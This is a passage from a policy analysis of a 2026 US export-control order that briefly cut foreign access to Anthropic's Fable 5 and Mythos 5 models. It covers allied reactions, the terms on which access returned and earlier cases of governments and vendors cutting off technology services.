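Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone for almost 19 days, while Mythos 5 returned sooner for some American organisations. A cloud contract that guarantees 99.9% availability allows less than nine hours of interruption a year, so the Fable 5 shutdown lasted as long as about 50 years of permitted interruptions. However, such contracts often excuse interruptions caused by government action. If the ministry with 10,000 servers had used Fable 5 as its hosted planning model, it would have lost that model on a Friday evening, but the open-weight model on its own machines would have kept working.

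According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, the British government spent the following weekend lobbying for special treatment but got none, and Washington reportedly replied that there was "zero chance" of an exemption. *US Export Controls Impact on UK Prime Minister's Advocacy* (Miller, 2026) reports that the British government denied Prime Minister Keir Starmer had sought one. Both accounts could be true if officials made the request without him.

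Reports also conflict on what the EU lost. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) listed NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the organisations the order cut off. But on 1 July the European Commission said Anthropic's invitation to ENISA had not yet led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA had therefore lost a promised service that its staff had not yet started using. Axios reported that the loss had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, but described no attack that succeeded as a result.

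The Commission's first response was mild, saying that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). French President Emmanuel Macron was blunter, ruling out buying such companies' models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch" (DW, *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns*, 2026). DW also reported that more than 170 technology executives signed a letter warning that the ban took the strongest tools away from cyber defenders while China's capabilities advanced. Clemens Fuest, president of the German economic institute ifo, called for more European data centres and chip factories, putting Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure at less than 5%, against 75% for the United States.

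Anthropic closed access to a service it openly controlled because the US government had ordered it to restrict that service. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a kill switch, but nobody used a hidden mechanism or accessed a customer's machine.

### The terms on which access returned

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The organisations were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Four days later he withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available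 again worldwide on 1 July.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to find and fix security weaknesses itself, tell officials about malicious use and help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In its own list of commitments, Anthropic also promises US officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research. The list includes no similar commitments to allied governments.

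Fable 5 also came back slightly changed, with a new filter that Anthropic had trained to block the method in Amazon's report. The filter blocks that method more than 99% of the time, but it also stops more harmless coding requests and passes them to an older model. Foreign customers had to accept this change although they had no part in the negotiations.

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September, more than three months after Anthropic agreed in principle to provide it, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The agency received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. The order against Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, so it cannot explain the whole Mythos 5 delay. OpenAI also faced government pressure. In June it limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at Washington's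 request.

### The Criminal Court and other cut-offs

A dispute over one email account had raised similar fears a year earlier. In February 2025 the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who had obtained an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

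Microsoft, however, said that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official, and that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court itself. In both versions, Khan lost his Microsoft account after the sanctions. It is unclear from either whether Microsoft or the court closed it, and whether Microsoft would have cut off the rest of the court if Khan had kept it. Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

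The sanctions generally forbid Americans to provide services to Khan, so the US government did not need to send Microsoft an order about his email. The government acted more directly against Ukraine in March 2025, when it suspended the country's access to a US government service that supplied commercial satellite images. The United States was then pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia, and it restored access within days of Ukraine accepting an American ceasefire proposal. The suspension is stronger evidence than the Fable 5 order that the United States will use access to technology as leverage over a partner.

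Companies also cut off customers on their own initiative. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* and its partners reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. A year later, Anthropic declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model for testing before release, although it gave similar American organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. ITPro described this as the company's decision, not the result of a government order.

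In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned Nayara. India had not adopted those sanctions. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A contract can limit what a company does on its own initiative, and the customer can sue to enforce it. But a contract would not have kept Fable 5 available to foreigners, because Anthropic would have risked prosecution by honouring it.

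### When the vendor itself is the risk

The Pentagon also fears losing control of AI systems it depends on, but its complaint is about the vendor. In September 2026, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic and accepted that a vendor's open influence over its models can be a security risk. A month earlier, a California court had rejected a parallel label and found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

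Both cases concern what the US government may buy, and the judges did not have to consider foreign customers. Chatham House, writing before either ruling, treated the supply chain risk label as part of a turbulent relationship between the administration and Anthropic that has consequences abroad, such as the EU's loss of promised access to Mythos. It did not suggest that allies should treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Macron objected to the US government's power over the company, which is the reverse of the Pentagon's objection.

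### How rare and how costly are cut-offs?

Defenders of American suppliers can reply that the June order did not target allies and did not last. It applied to every foreign national, and Washington reversed it in under three weeks, after American executives and foreign leaders had criticised it. Some outlets attributed the reversal to that criticism and to fears that foreign rivals would catch up, but officials did not confirm this. Ten days later, the United States loosened its export rules for the UAE. No publicly known American order has shut down an allied ministry's entire cloud service.

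Cut-offs also hurt the supplier state, because they give foreign customers a reason to buy elsewhere. It is unclear whether that harm is large enough to deter a government. DW quoted Jay Ritter, an American expert on stock market listings, as saying that a prediction market put the chance of Anthropic announcing a listing before November at 85%, and that this figure had barely moved in the week after the order. Investors apparently expected a short dispute. Macron's warning may matter more in the long run, but only if it changes what customers buy.

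The claim that cut-offs are rare also rests on a short record. Dawn cited an export control expert who said the Commerce Department had never before used its power over emerging technologies this way. Few governments depended on hosted AI models before 2024, so there was little for Washington to withdraw. A quick reversal also helps some customers less than others. A three-week interruption would be a nuisance for an office that uses a model to draft letters, but could be disastrous for a team using one to repel a cyberattack.

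Chatham House objects to Washington's unpredictability as well as to its ban on foreign access to two AI models. In June alone, Washington asked companies for voluntary safety tests, told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit government use, and imposed and then lifted the ban. An allied ministry could adapt to a strict but stable rule, perhaps by choosing a different model, but it cannot plan around a rule that may change before it has finished moving its data.

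### Terms that would make an assurance credible

Several proposals would make American promises more predictable, though most of their authors were thinking mainly of the United States or its companies:

- **Published conditions.** The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish the security and reporting requirements for the Gulf chip sales. G42 could then show that it had met them, and outsiders could see whether Washington had changed them.
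- **A longer term.** New Lines Institute suggests extending the UAE's chip agreement through 2030 and writing chip trackers into the rules between the two countries. The UAE would get a longer commitment and accept closer monitoring in return.
- **A process set by law.** Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It does not propose a notice period for customers, which allied buyers would have to request themselves.
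- **A role for Congress.** McCaul and Moolenaar wanted lawmakers to help decide when and with whom the United States shares advanced AI. A law is harder to reverse than a letter from a minister, although Congress could also make it stricter.
- **An agreed threshold.** Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it and how easily someone could find it.

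According to Anthropic, the jailbreak behind the June order would have scored low on the first of those measures, because other models could do the same things. A shared scale might therefore have given officials a reason to ask for a fix before cutting off access. But the companies drafting the scale would be judging their own products, so governments would probably want someone else to assign the scores.

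Leaders at the G7 summit in June 2026 discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most capable models. Chatham House warns that this would deepen fears of a gap between members and non-members. It recommends that middle powers also cooperate to build AI with limited resources and prepare for a shared crisis. Membership would protect a country from a sudden order only if the scheme required Washington to consult its partners first.

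In April 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would contest in court any government order to suspend cloud services in Europe, and would write that commitment into its contracts with European governments. Microsoft would also keep copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if it lost in court. Those partners would still need data centres, engineers and a supply of chips. To keep a hosted AI model running, they would also need its weights, which often belong to another company.
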